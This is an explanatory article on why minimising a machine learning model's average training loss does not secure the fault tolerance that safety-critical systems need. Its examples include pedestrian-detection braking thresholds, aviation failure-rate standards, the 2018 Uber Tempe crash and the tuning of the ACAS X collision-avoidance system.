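# Why a loss function may fail to capture what fault tolerance requires in deployed machine learning

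## What a loss function measures and what a safety requirement demands

A machine learning model is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from data. A programmer chooses its general form but leaves open a large set of numbers called parameters (millions or billions in a modern neural network). A training procedure then adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples reasonably well. A formula called the loss function scores how wrong each output is, and training lowers the average score over the examples.

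Engineers now build machine learning models into cars, aircraft and medical devices. Safety engineers in these fields have long started from the harm a system could do and asked how often people would tolerate it. They assume that parts will go wrong and design the system to stay safe anyway, a property called fault tolerance. A system can therefore be safe even if its model makes frequent mistakes, while a very low average loss doesn't guarantee that the system is safe.

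### Training lowers an average

Take a car that brakes by itself when someone steps into the road. A camera supplies images, and a model, the pedestrian detector, gives for each image a probability that a person is ahead. The training examples are images x₁ to xₙ, each with a label y from a human annotator: 1 for a pedestrian, 0 for none. Write f_w(x) for the detector's output when its parameters have the values w, and L for the loss function. Training searches for the w that makes this average as small as possible:

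$$\hat{R}(w)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_w(x_i),\,y_i\big)$$

A common choice for L is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct label. If a pedestrian is present and the model outputs 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. At 0.6 it is 0.51, and at 0.01 it is 4.6.

The designer wants to lower the expected loss over every image the car will ever meet. Nobody has all those images, so the designer lowers the average loss over the collected ones instead. Statisticians call the expected loss "risk" and the average "empirical risk", but safety engineers use "risk" to mean the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Delseny, Gabreau and colleagues (2021) warn in a footnote that the two notions have nothing to do with each other. Their white paper, *Machine Learning in Certified Systems*, came from a French working group that included Airbus, Renault and Thales.

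A count of missed pedestrians can't serve as the training loss because it isn't differentiable. The optimizer repeatedly computes the slope of the average loss with respect to each parameter and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the loss. *Neural Network Training and Non-Differentiable Objective Functions* (2023) explains that backpropagation, which computes these slopes, applies the chain rule through the whole network, so every part of the model and the loss itself must be differentiable. Suppose the car treats any output above 0.5 as a person. If a small parameter change raises the output for a pedestrian from 0.30 to 0.31, the count of misses doesn't change, so its slope is zero and the optimizer can't tell which way to adjust the parameters. At 0.5 the count jumps and has no slope at all. The logarithmic loss, however, falls slightly with every such increase in the output.

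The loss also has to be quick to compute, since the optimizer evaluates it repeatedly on a great many examples. A loss that required a simulated drive or a doctor's opinion for each image would give the designer more information about harm, but it could make training impractically slow.

Designers therefore use a second number, the metric, to judge the model after training. For a pedestrian detector, it might be recall, the share of real pedestrians that the detector finds. *Loss Functions and Metrics in Deep Learning* (2023) points out that loss values are often arbitrary and hard to interpret. An engineer can rank a detector with a loss of 0.05 above one that scored 0.07 on the same data, but can't tell from those values whether either is safe enough to use in a car.

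### Fault, error, failure

Safety engineers distinguish between failures, errors and faults, and the standard source for these terms is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues. A failure occurs when a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the wrong internal state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) applies this causal chain to learned models.

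In the braking car, the fault might be a detector that is weak on people in dark clothing at night, because the training set held few pictures of them. That fault can have no effect for months. Then such a person steps out, and the detector outputs 0.02. Burton calls an input of this kind a triggering condition. The output is an error, and if the car drives on, the system has failed. But Burton also puts a processing step after the model, which can compare its output with a redundant calculation or check it for plausibility. Suppose the car also has a radar, which registers an object ahead, and the brakes come on. The system has then tolerated the fault, because the error did not lead to a failure.

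A system can also fail while meeting its specification exactly. Avizienis, Laprie and Randell, in *Dependability and its Threats*, count it as a failure when the specification did not adequately describe the system's function. This matters for learned components because they have no conventional written specification. According to the US National Academies report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), the training examples take its place, and that specification is always incomplete because nobody can collect an example of every possible input.

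A safety requirement has a different form from an average. Burton's example starts from "detect a pedestrian in the road", which is too vague to use. Engineers must specify what counts as a pedestrian, how distant or hidden a pedestrian the car must detect, and how many wrong outputs in a row the car can tolerate before it does something unsafe. The resulting requirement is that the output meets certain guarantees whenever certain assumptions about the surroundings hold. No one can prove this for every input a car might meet, so in practice engineers require it to hold with at least a stated probability.

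### Where the tolerated rates come from

Aviation has the most explicit scale. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance *System Design and Analysis* (2024) ties the allowable probability of a failure condition to its severity.

| Severity | Typical effect | Tolerated average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, some discomfort | about 10⁻³ or less |
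| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew | about 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | about 10⁻⁹ or less |

The last figure, one in a billion, dates from the 1960s, when British regulators worked out a safety standard for Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at roughly one per million flight hours and guessed that the aircraft's systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a ceiling of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system-related catastrophes together. Checking this total was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred ways to fail catastrophically and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹. *System Design and Analysis*, older guidance from Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), acknowledges that the hundred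 was an arbitrary assumption.

Besides this number, the FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and designers must assume that any single part will fail, however improbable that is. The FAA keeps the old values because the record in service has been acceptable. For 2022, the National Academies cite a fatality risk equivalent to one fatal accident in about 25,000 years of flying every day.

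The best image-recognition algorithm the committee cites classifies 97.0 percent of images correctly on ImageNet, a standard benchmark of labelled photographs, while a common baseline for a safety-critical system is an error rate of 10⁻⁹. The 97.0 percent figure comes from a 2019 paper and probably counts an answer as correct when the true label is among the model's five best guesses. This matters little, because even a classifier that was right 99.9 percent of the time would have an error rate a million times the baseline.

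The benchmark figure is per image, aviation's is per flight hour, and the committee gives no unit for its 10⁻⁹. Delseny and colleagues show how to convert a miss rate per obstacle into one per hour. If a detector misses one obstacle in a thousand and a car in the city meets one obstacle a minute, the detector misses 0.06 obstacles per hour. In the countryside, where the car meets one obstacle an hour, the same detector misses 0.001 per hour. The hourly failure rate therefore depends on where the car drives as well as on the detector. If the detector missed 3% of obstacles, the city figure would be nearly two per hour.

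Under the JAA guidance, the numerical method does not directly apply to software, because nobody can tell how many mistakes remain in a finished program. Engineers instead follow standards that control how people write and check the code. Delseny and colleagues doubt that this approach works for a learned model, because part of the model's error is random, as with hardware. They therefore suggest including the acceptable error rate in the system's specification, as is done for a hardware part.

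The comparison of 97% with one in a billion is therefore rough, but it still supports the National Academies' conclusion that existing machine learning methods alone cannot close a gap of that size. The system has to reach the tolerated rate even though the machine learning component does not. For instance, it can use radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance by laser), which still work when the camera-based recognition fails.

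### From harm to an average, one substitution at a time

Designers make four substitutions to get from what people care about to the quantity the optimizer lowers. They make each one for a good reason, but it can leave something out.

1. Harm to people becomes a safety requirement. Engineers write down the hazards they can foresee, and any hazard that nobody foresaw drops out here.
2. The safety requirement becomes a metric, such as recall on a set of test images. The order and the consequences of mistakes can disappear: ten misses spread over ten pedestrians, each corrected in the next image, give the same recall as ten misses in a row on one pedestrian, who may die.
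3. The metric becomes a loss that is smooth and cheap. The line between a right and a wrong decision blurs, so that the average loss can fall because outputs for pedestrians already found rise from 0.90 to 0.99, while the car finds nobody new.
4. The loss becomes an average over the data collected. Situations missing from the data count for nothing, and good results on common images can outweigh bad results on rare ones.

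Optimizing the loss further does not restore any part of the safety requirement that the metric, the loss function or the training images left out. A detector with zero average loss on its training images meets the requirement only to the extent that all three preserve it.

### Varshney's argument

Varshney (2016) gave the first clear statement of the problem in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*, and knew of no earlier work that had examined machine learning with precise definitions of safety from decision theory. The paper defines safety as the reduction of both risk and epistemic uncertainty for harmful events. Risk is the expected cost of harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty applies when they are unknown because we lack knowledge that could in principle be obtained. An outcome counts as harmful only if its cost passes some threshold, so a badly compressed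 video is not a safety matter. Varshney argues that training to minimize average loss addresses risk but not epistemic uncertainty.

One objection to using average loss is that its mathematical justification relies on a large number of cases, and a deployed model may meet only a few. A good average over millions of cases gives little assurance to a hospital that uses a diagnostic model on a few patients, because the losses on those patients can be far above the average, even if no other model has a lower average.

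Varshney also argues that the training data may not represent the deployment distribution, the mix of situations the system meets in use. The examples may come from a different distribution, and it may be impossible to find out which one. Even a representative sample can have no examples in large regions where cases are improbable. In those regions, the model's output depends on assumptions built into its form, with no data to support it.

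A loss function compares a predicted label with the true one and returns a number, but the harm a mistake does to people may depend on the situation. It also depends on whose interests are counted. In loan approval, the usual loss function matches the lender's aim of approving only people likely to repay, while applicants want to be approved and society wants protected groups to be treated fairly.

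Varshney thought lowering the average loss was enough for ranking news stories or choosing video compression, where mistakes do little harm and data is plentiful, but not for diagnosis, lending or prison sentencing.

The paper offers an argument without experiments, and its objection to the loss is easier to answer than its objection to the data. The formula for the average allows a loss that depends on the situation and counts human cost, and Varshney describes one. With the right costs and representative data, the average would estimate expected harm. The objection to the loss therefore concerns a habit, which designers could change if they knew the costs. Theory does little to resolve the objection to the data. Delseny and colleagues work through a classical bound on how far a model's error in use can exceed its error in training. For a model of typical deep-learning complexity, the bound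 requires around 10¹⁵ training examples to hold the difference to about 10⁻⁵. They call the approach correct in theory and intractable in practice, though researchers have since proved tighter bounds for some cases.

Delseny and colleagues also find a difficulty in Varshney's definition. An expected cost combines severity and probability into a single number, while the aviation standard keeps them separate. With a single number, a designer can offset a slightly likelier crash with fewer minor injuries. The FAA's scale instead limits the probability of each level of severity separately. Its ban on catastrophic single failures concerns how the parts of a system depend on one another, which an average over one component's outputs doesn't measure.

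Five years after Varshney, the white paper still listed designing loss functions that account for safety objectives as an open challenge. In its example, the usual loss for a pedestrian detector does not distinguish missing a person, which is catastrophic, from a false alarm that makes the car brake unnecessarily.

The National Academies reached a similar judgment in 2025. In finding 3-8, their committee concluded that current learned components fall short of safety-critical standards because the statistical assumptions behind them give rare events too little weight, and because they are not guaranteed to work equally well in every condition they may encounter. The finding reflects knowledge as of the end of 2024 and covers physical systems such as vehicles, medical robots and the power grid, not chatbots. The committee wants components redesigned to maintain verified levels of accuracy throughout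 their intended conditions, with training data engineered scenario by scenario. This is in slight tension with its statement elsewhere that learned components will never be perfect and that system design must allow for it. The two positions are consistent only if the verified level for each component can be far less strict than one error in a billion, with the rest of the system making up the difference.

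## Setting a cost for each kind of error

Engineers who know that missing a pedestrian is far worse than a false alarm can quantify the difference and use the numbers without retraining the detector. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows how to turn such numbers into decisions.

### From costs to a threshold

The engineer starts with a cost matrix, a table with a row for each action and a column for each true state of the world. For the braking car it has four entries.

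| | Person ahead | Road clear |
|---|---|---|
| Brake hard | 0 | C_false |
| Drive on | C_miss | 0 |

C_false is the extra cost of braking hard when nobody is there, and C_miss is the extra cost of driving on when somebody is. Elkan requires only that the wrong decision in each column cost more than the right one. If only one column met this condition, one action would always be best and the car would not need a detector.

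Let p be the probability that a person is ahead. Braking then has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false, because it is a mistake only if the road is clear. Driving on has an expected cost of p × C_miss. The car should brake when driving on costs more:

$$p\,C_{miss} > (1-p)\,C_{false} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p > \frac{C_{false}}{C_{false}+C_{miss}}$$

With equal costs, the threshold is 0.5, the default in standard classifiers. If a miss costs 10,000 times as much as a false alarm, the threshold falls to 1/10,001, or about 1 in 10,000, and the car should brake even when the road is 99.9 percent certain to be clear. Elkan similarly notes that a bank can be right to refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate.

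Only the ratio of the two costs affects the threshold, so nobody has to put a dollar value on a life, but no amount of image data can determine the right ratio. The threshold is about one divided by the ratio, so a tenfold error in the ratio moves the threshold about tenfold. Suppose an image has a 1 in 3,000 chance of containing a person. At a ratio of 10,000, driving on has an expected cost of 3.3 false alarms, so the car should brake, while at a ratio of 1,000 the expected cost is a third of a false alarm, so the car should carry on.

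Engineers who can't agree on the ratio of error costs can still choose a model that does well over the plausible range. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) proposes a score for medical classifiers that averages cost-weighted performance over the range of disease frequencies a clinic might see. The score helps a hospital choose between models, but someone still has to set the decision threshold.

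Elkan recommends training the model on the data as they are and applying the costs afterwards, though designers can also use the costs to weight the examples during training. With the first method, designers can adjust to a change in the costs by setting a new threshold, without retraining the model.

The rule also works with more than two actions, which makes a large difference for a car. The National Academies point out that a car unsure about an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and get a better look. Suppose easing off has a tenth of the cost of a false alarm when the road is clear, and reduces the expected cost when a person is there from 10,000 to 2,000, because the car has more time to react. To choose the action with the lowest expected cost, the car should ease off when the probability that a person is there is above about 1 in 80,000, and brake hard only when it is above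 about 1 in 2,200. Between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 2,200, the car now slows down instead of making an emergency stop. Handing the case to a fallback is another action with its own cost.

### Calibration where data are scarce

All of this assumes that the detector is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match observed frequencies. Among the images for which a calibrated detector outputs 1 in 10,000, one in every 10,000 contains a person. An output ten times too low has the same effect on the car as a cost ratio ten times too low. If the detector outputs 1 in 100,000 for a type of night scene in which a person is present 1 time in 100, the car drives on, although the expected cost of doing so is about a hundred times that of braking.

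Some badly calibrated models are still useful. Elkan notes that naive Bayesian classifiers tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1 but usually rank examples in the right order. An engineer can then try many thresholds on labelled data and keep the one with the lowest total cost. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, note that this search needs only an accurate ranking. But it finds one threshold for one cost ratio. When costs differ from case to case, each case needs its own threshold and the probabilities themselves have to be accurate. Zadrozny and Elkan therefore developed methods for correcting them in *Obtaining calibrated probability estimates from decision trees and naive Bayesian classifiers*.

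According to the National Academies, experience shows that calibration takes comparatively little data, provided the data closely resemble what the system will meet in use. At a threshold of 1 in 10,000, it can still take a lot. Suppose an engineer collects 1,000 images for which the detector outputs 1 in 10,000, and finds no pedestrian in any of them. This is weak evidence that the output is accurate, because if the true frequency were 1 in 1,000, ten times the stated figure, the engineer would still find none about 37 percent of the time. With 10,000 images the two frequencies are easier to distinguish, since the engineer would expect one pedestrian if the detector is right and ten if the true frequency is 1 in 1,000. The images also have to come from separate situations, because 10,000 successive frames of the same empty road provide little more information than one frame.

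### Why the costs are hard to write down

Costs are hard to write down partly because, as Varshney noted, they depend on the situation. Elkan gives an example where this dependence is easy to state. Refusing a fraudulent card payment is worth $20 to the bank, and refusing a legitimate one costs it $20 because it annoys the customer. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving a legitimate one earns 2 percent of it. With these figures, the bank should refuse a $100 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 15 percent, and a $10,000 payment if it is above about 2 percent.

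A car has no equivalent of the amount on the receipt. If a lorry is following closely, a needless emergency stop might cost 50 times as much as on an empty road, which would raise the braking threshold from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 200. The cost of a miss also varies with the car's speed and with who is in front of it. Some researchers have tried to account for these differences when training driving models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes penalties that depend on whether the car hits a pedestrian, a vehicle or a fixed object, and others that depend on speed or damage. Designers have to choose the sizes of these penalties themselves, because the safety standards examined in the review do not define safety in a form that could serve as an objective.

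People affected by the car also want different things from it. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) list passengers, manufacturers, regulators, pedestrians and nearby residents among the stakeholders, and add that the weight each deserves may change if the car drives in another region. They found no research on how to measure whether a given set of costs serves these people well. Designers commonly adjust the costs until the trained model behaves acceptably, largely without examining the consequences of that tuning.

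Some harms may not fit on one scale. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (Wongpiromsarn, 2026) gives the safety of property and the safety of animals as an example of two requirements where neither ranks above the other and the two are not equal. Knox and colleagues propose money as a common unit for driving. This would at least make the trade-offs visible, but it doesn't help people who reject the amount of money assigned to each harm.

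The same paper shows that the numbers can be badly wrong. It compares how published reward functions for autonomous driving score three drives: one that reaches its destination, one that crashes halfway, and one in which the car stays parked. Of the nine functions published in enough detail for the calculation, seven scored the crash above staying parked.

For the other two reward functions, Knox and colleagues could work out the crash rate at which driving would score no better than staying parked. Suppose a function gives 100 for a completed trip, 0 for staying parked and −900 for a crash. Driving then scores higher on average as long as fewer than one trip in ten ends in a crash. They compared such break-even rates with accident statistics, and none of the nine functions required safer driving than their rough estimate for a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Even under the strictest, a car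 that crashed 2,000 times as often as that driver would have scored at least as well by driving as by staying parked. These were research projects, one of them set in a racing game, and their designers had a practical reason to keep the penalty small, since a model penalised too heavily for crashes early in training may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

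The matrix can't express the cumulative effect of false alarms, because it gives the thousandth needless stop the same weight as the first. A driver whose car keeps stopping for nothing may switch the system off, and then it protects nobody. A low threshold makes this more likely. When the car stops at a probability of exactly 1 in 10,000, the road is empty 9,999 times out of 10,000.

### Ranking requirements instead of pricing them

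If every error has a finite cost, avoiding enough jolts outweighs causing a collision. For example, if a collision costs a million times as much as a jolt, then avoiding slightly more than a million jolts justifies one collision. Engineers who find this unacceptable can rank the requirements instead of setting exchange rates between them.

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) described such a system in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*. Their company, nuTonomy, used it on its self-driving cars. Each rule in a rulebook is a formula that measures how badly a drive violates it. A speed-limit rule might measure the time spent above the limit, and a rule against harming people might measure the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies. Slowing down therefore reduces the violation even when the car can't avoid a collision. The rules are ordered by priority.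 In the simplest case, a strict ranking, the car compares two possible paths on the top rule and uses the next rule only if they tie. *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) gives a small example with "no collision" at the top, lane keeping and the speed limit together in the middle, and comfort at the bottom. Under that ranking, a car will cross a lane marking to avoid an obstacle, and no gain in comfort can make up for a collision.

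The problem with a strict ranking is that two paths almost never tie exactly. Suppose one path has a collision probability of 1.00 in a billion and the other 0.99 in a billion, but the second takes twice as long and throws the passengers about. A strict ranking picks the second. Comfort, speed and the traffic rules below the top one hardly ever affect the choice. If staying parked is an option and carries no collision risk, the car never leaves.

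Wongpiromsarn avoids this by giving each rule a tolerated level of risk, γ. If ρ is the risk that a path carries under a rule, the path's violation of that rule is

$$\max(\rho-\gamma,\;0)$$

Every path with a collision probability below the tolerated level scores zero, so these paths tie and the lower-priority rules decide between them. If the tolerated probability is, say, one in a hundred million, the car in the example takes the smoother path. The drawback is that the car can again accept more collision risk for comfort, up to the tolerated level. Aviation's tolerated failure rates work similarly.

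Ranking does not remove the disagreements over whose interests count. In one example, Censi and colleagues rank collisions for which the car is at fault above collisions that others cause, so the car hits an obstacle in its own lane rather than swerve into an oncoming vehicle. Passengers and insurers might well rank the two differently. Censi and colleagues would ideally leave such priorities to national regulation after public debate. The right order also depends on the situation. *ScenicRules* (2026), a set of test scenarios for driving software, gives the example of an ambulance on duty, which may need to put progress above keeping to its side of the road.

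Designers can combine the two methods. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) explains that a weighted sum of costs corresponds to a rulebook in which all rules have equal rank, and a strict ranking to one in which no two rules do. For example, a designer can rank collision avoidance first and use weights at a lower rank to trade off comfort against travel time, where a wrong weight does less damage.

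### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving software, and an operator sat at the wheel to take over in emergencies. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's records to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash.

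The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that Uber's system first detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next four seconds, the system switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. It discarded her earlier positions at each change, so it could not determine that she was crossing. It never classified her as a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to expect them.

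The software did not place her in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. By then, avoiding her required harder braking than Uber allowed the software to apply. Uber had programmed it to respond to such emergencies with a one-second pause, called action suppression, during which it held back the brakes while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms would cause unnecessary extreme manoeuvres. The operator was supposed to step in, but the software gave no alert when the pause began. When the pause ended, 0.2 seconds remained before impact. The software then followed another rule, which was to sound an alert and slow the car gently if the maximum permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision. The car was travelling at 39 mph just before it hit her.

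In terms of the cost matrix, the pause raised the threshold for hard braking above 1, so for a full second the car would not have braked hard even if it was certain a person was ahead. The rule that applied after the pause did not count a slower impact as a benefit. Uber's worry about false alarms had some basis. Over the previous year and a half, its test cars had been in 37 crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The figures don't show that needless braking caused any of these, but they illustrate the risk of being hit from behind when a car stops without reason.

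The design depended on an operator watching the road, but this operator had looked down for about five of the last six seconds, and her phone account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB named her failure to monitor both the road and the software as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against the inattention that automation encourages, and traced all three to a poor safety culture. A few months earlier, Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The investigators also listed as factors the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

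Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements with its braking system on, assuming perfect sensors. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The system began braking only 1.4 seconds before the original time of impact, but slowing the car gave her time to walk out of the way.

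The pause was therefore one cause among several, and the software's failure to follow her path used up more of the available time. The NTSB accepted that a brief pause may be technically reasonable in a system still under development. It objected to combining the pause with a design that would not brake just to soften an impact, when there were so few other safeguards to keep a software error from causing a death. Uber has since removed the pause, allowed braking to build up four times as fast, and left Volvo's system on. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, so it remained unclear how often the car would brake unnecessarily at the 45 mph it was allowed in Tempe.

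## The cost function of an aircraft collision avoidance system

Uber handled false alarms with a hand-written rule, the one-second pause, and aircraft designers also relied on hand-written rules for decades. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which is mandatory on large airliners worldwide, tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders and advises pilots to climb or descend when a collision threatens. Its rules are so entangled that version 7.1, which made only a few changes, took nearly six years. In 2009 the FAA began research on a successor, Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X). Its engineers assign a cost to each outcome, and a computer uses those costs to work out when to alert the pilots.

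### Pricing a near-collision

The approach comes from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010), in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic*, started with a cost that has only two terms:

$$c = C + \lambda A$$

C is 1 if the two aircraft come too close during an encounter, A is 1 if the system alerts the pilots, and each is otherwise 0. The number λ is the weight given to an alert relative to a near-collision. Designers may find it hard to choose λ directly, so Kochenderfer and colleagues suggested computing the best logic for many values of λ, simulating each one, and keeping the λ whose logic reaches the required level of safety. They also proved that no other logic with the same alert rate has a lower rate of near-collisions. The designer can therefore choose between pairs of rates, which is easier than deciding how much worse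 a collision is than an alert. The proof holds only within the model of how aircraft move, and they warned that an inaccurate model can increase collisions or alerts.

The working system needed more terms. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2013), in *Optimized Airborne Collision Avoidance in Mixed Equipage Environments*, list the costs in one version of ACAS X, including these:

| Event | Cost | Number that costs as much as one near mid-air collision |
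|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 | 1 |
| Strengthening (a faster climb or descent in the same direction) | 0.009 | about 111 |
| Reversal (from climb to descent, or the other way round) | 0.008 | 125 |
| Alert | 0.0025 | 400 |
| Weakening | 0.001 | 1,000 |

In a near mid-air collision, two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The engineers set the costs by repeatedly adjusting them and examining the resulting behaviour. The ratio of 400 alerts to one near-collision is not an estimate of what an alert is worth to a pilot or an airline.

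### From costs to a table of actions

The computer describes an encounter by five quantities: the other aircraft's relative altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they might collide, and the current advisory with the pilot's response to it. A grid over these quantities has about 15 million points, each a possible situation. For every point, the computer finds the advisory with the lowest expected total cost from then on.

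It does this by dynamic programming, which starts from the end of an encounter and works backwards. Let J_k(s) be the lowest expected cost from situation s when k decisions remain, with J₀ = 0. Then

$$J_k(s)=\min_a\Big[\,C(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,J_{k-1}(s')\Big]$$

C(s,a) is the immediate cost of advisory a in situation s, and T(s,a,s′) is the probability that the encounter moves to situation s′ one second later. Since the computer already has the value of J_{k−1} for every situation, each step requires only a weighted sum and a comparison.

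Suppose two aircraft are converging. Alerting now costs 0.0025 and leaves a 0.2 percent chance of a near-collision, which costs 1, so the expected cost is 0.0045. If the system waits a second, there is a 30 percent chance that the aircraft will still be converging, in which case the best course has an expected cost of 0.006. Otherwise the threat will have passed and the cost is zero. The expected cost of waiting is 0.3 × 0.006 = 0.0018, so the table entry is "no advisory". If the chance of still converging were 90 percent, waiting would cost 0.0054 and the entry would be an alert.

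The braking threshold in the previous section does not account for this option of acting later. Kochenderfer and colleagues construct a case in which alerting now leaves some risk, alerting a second later leaves none, and never alerting makes a conflict certain. A rule that alerts whenever the probability of conflict passes a threshold will alert too early in this case, whatever the threshold, while a policy computed by dynamic programming will alert a second later.

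In flight, the sensors don't give an exact position, so ACAS X keeps a set of possible situations with a weight for each. It uses these weights to average the table's costs for each advisory and picks the advisory with the lowest average.

Some costs depend on history that the grid doesn't include, so the system adds them in flight. A reversal within ten seconds of an earlier advisory adds 0.05 to the cost, six times the reversal's cost in the table. Below about 1,000 feet, every advisory has an infinite cost, which overrides all other costs. The engineers computed the table without these "online costs", so the proof of optimality doesn't cover the combined system.

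### Fifteen months of tuning

*Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes how the team adjusted the costs for the airliner version, ACAS Xa. The team produced nine versions of the logic in fifteen months. Each time, the engineers computed a new table, simulated it and TCAS on the same encounters, listed the areas where ACAS X did worse, and changed the costs that seemed responsible. They estimated safety from millions of encounters generated by a model of US air traffic, which was built from nine months of radar recordings. They measured nuisance alerts by replaying more than 100,000 real encounters from 21 busy terminal areas.

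All nine versions were substantially safer than TCAS in these simulations, but pilots would have disliked the early ones. The first three alerted less often than TCAS but issued more commands to climb or descend, the most disruptive kind of alert. The engineers raised the general cost of alerting and added a term that grows with the difference between the aircraft's current vertical speed and the advised one. In the next six versions, advice to level off or limit vertical speed replaced many of the commands to climb or descend.

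The first version issued nearly five times as many reversals as TCAS. In one encounter it reversed ten times in 21 seconds, which would have given the pilots a rapid series of contradictory instructions, and it still failed to resolve the encounter. The engineers raised the cost of a reversal and made the cost of any further reversal infinite.

The total number of alerts had looked good from the start and did not reveal either problem. The engineers found both by also counting disruptive alerts and reversals separately and by examining hundreds of encounters one by one. Once they could describe a bad pattern in general terms, they could search for it automatically. People had to notice that a cost was missing because dynamic programming only found the best logic for the costs it was given.

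The final version of ACAS X had a collision risk ratio of 1.48 percent, against 3.60 percent for TCAS. The risk ratio is the probability of a near mid-air collision with the system divided by the probability without it. For every 1,000 near-collisions that would happen with no system, there would be about 15 with ACAS X and 36 with TCAS. ACAS X itself would cause slightly more than half of the 15. It also issued 28 percent fewer disruptive alerts and about two thirds fewer reversals.

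Holland and colleagues put the fall in the overall alert rate at 59 percent in the abstract and the summary of results, but at 50 percent in the discussion of the nine versions. Their breakdown by operator supports the first figure. Alerts fell by 62 percent for major airlines, 64 percent for regional airlines and 52 percent for business jets. If these three groups cover all the flights, the overall reduction must lie between 52 and 64 percent, so it cannot be 50 percent.

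The team required ACAS X to match or beat TCAS on every metric. It did so on all but strengthened advisories, which rose by 6 percent. They rose because the engineers had built a preference for gentle advisories into the costs. ACAS X starts with the gentlest advisory expected to be safe and strengthens it if the aircraft keep converging, whereas TCAS often starts with a disruptive one and weakens it later.

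### Compressing the table into a network

ACAS Xu, the version for unmanned aircraft, can also advise turns, and its table for turns is much larger. It scores five advisories (no advisory, or a weak or strong turn to either side) at 120 million grid points. Even after engineers had cut the table's size by a factor of 180, it took up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers. In *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) trained a neural network to reproduce the scores with about 600,000 parameters, which take up 2.4 megabytes.

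This adds a second objective. The table already accounts for the costs of collisions and alerts, and the network's training loss measures only how well the network copies the table. Squared error is the usual loss for copying numbers, but it ignores how the advisories rank. Suppose the two best advisories at some grid point have nearly equal scores, where higher is better, and two networks reproduce the other three scores exactly.

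| | Strong left | Weak left | Sum of squared errors | Advisory chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original table | 10.0 | 9.8 | | Strong left |
| Network A | 9.8 | 10.0 | 0.08 | Weak left |
| Network B | 10.5 | 9.3 | 0.50 | Strong left |

Network A has less than a sixth of B's squared error but picks the wrong advisory. By the table's scores, that advisory is only 0.2 worse than the right one. But the system chooses again every second, and Julian and colleagues note that in many situations the top two scores are close, so the network's overall strategy can be very different from the table's. When they trained the network with squared error, it matched the table's turning advisories only 72 to 74 percent of the time.

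They replaced it with an asymmetric loss, which multiplies the squared error if the network scores the best advisory too low or any other advisory too high. The multiplier for the best advisory is four times as large, because there are four others. With multipliers of, say, 20 and 5, network A's loss becomes 20 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.04 = 1.0. Network B's errors are both in the harmless direction, so its loss stays at 0.50 and training now favours B. The network they trained with the asymmetric loss kept 90 to 94 percent of the turning advisories.

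The trained network disagreed with the table at 2 percent of all grid points. This is lower than its error on turns, presumably because most grid points call for no advisory, which the network reproduces more easily.

Julian and colleagues rejected a simpler loss that depended only on the best advisory, because the system must also average the advisories' scores over the possible positions of the other aircraft.

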